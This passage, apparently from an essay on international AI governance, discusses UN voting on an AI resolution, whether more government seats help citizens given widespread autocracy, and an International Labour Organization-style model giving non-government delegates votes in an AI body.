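Poorer states can also win votes at the UN, where a committee passed November's draft resolution on AI over American and EU objections. A General Assembly majority can set an agenda, but it can't force anyone to provide AI chips.

More seats for governments might not give their people more say. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's population lived under autocracies. A government that jails its critics might use a seat to argue for cheaper surveillance software. An extra seat does help voters in a democracy, because it gives their government something to bargain with, though few elections will be decided by a delegate's vote about AI agents.

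The International Labour Organization has given people outside government a vote since 1919. Each country sends four delegates to its yearly conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and the last two can vote against their own government. An AI body could reserve a vote in each delegation for a citizen chosen by lot, or for someone picked by an assembly at home. Some governments have sent the labour conference workers' delegates from unions they control. The conference can refuse to admit such delegates, and an AI body would need the same power.
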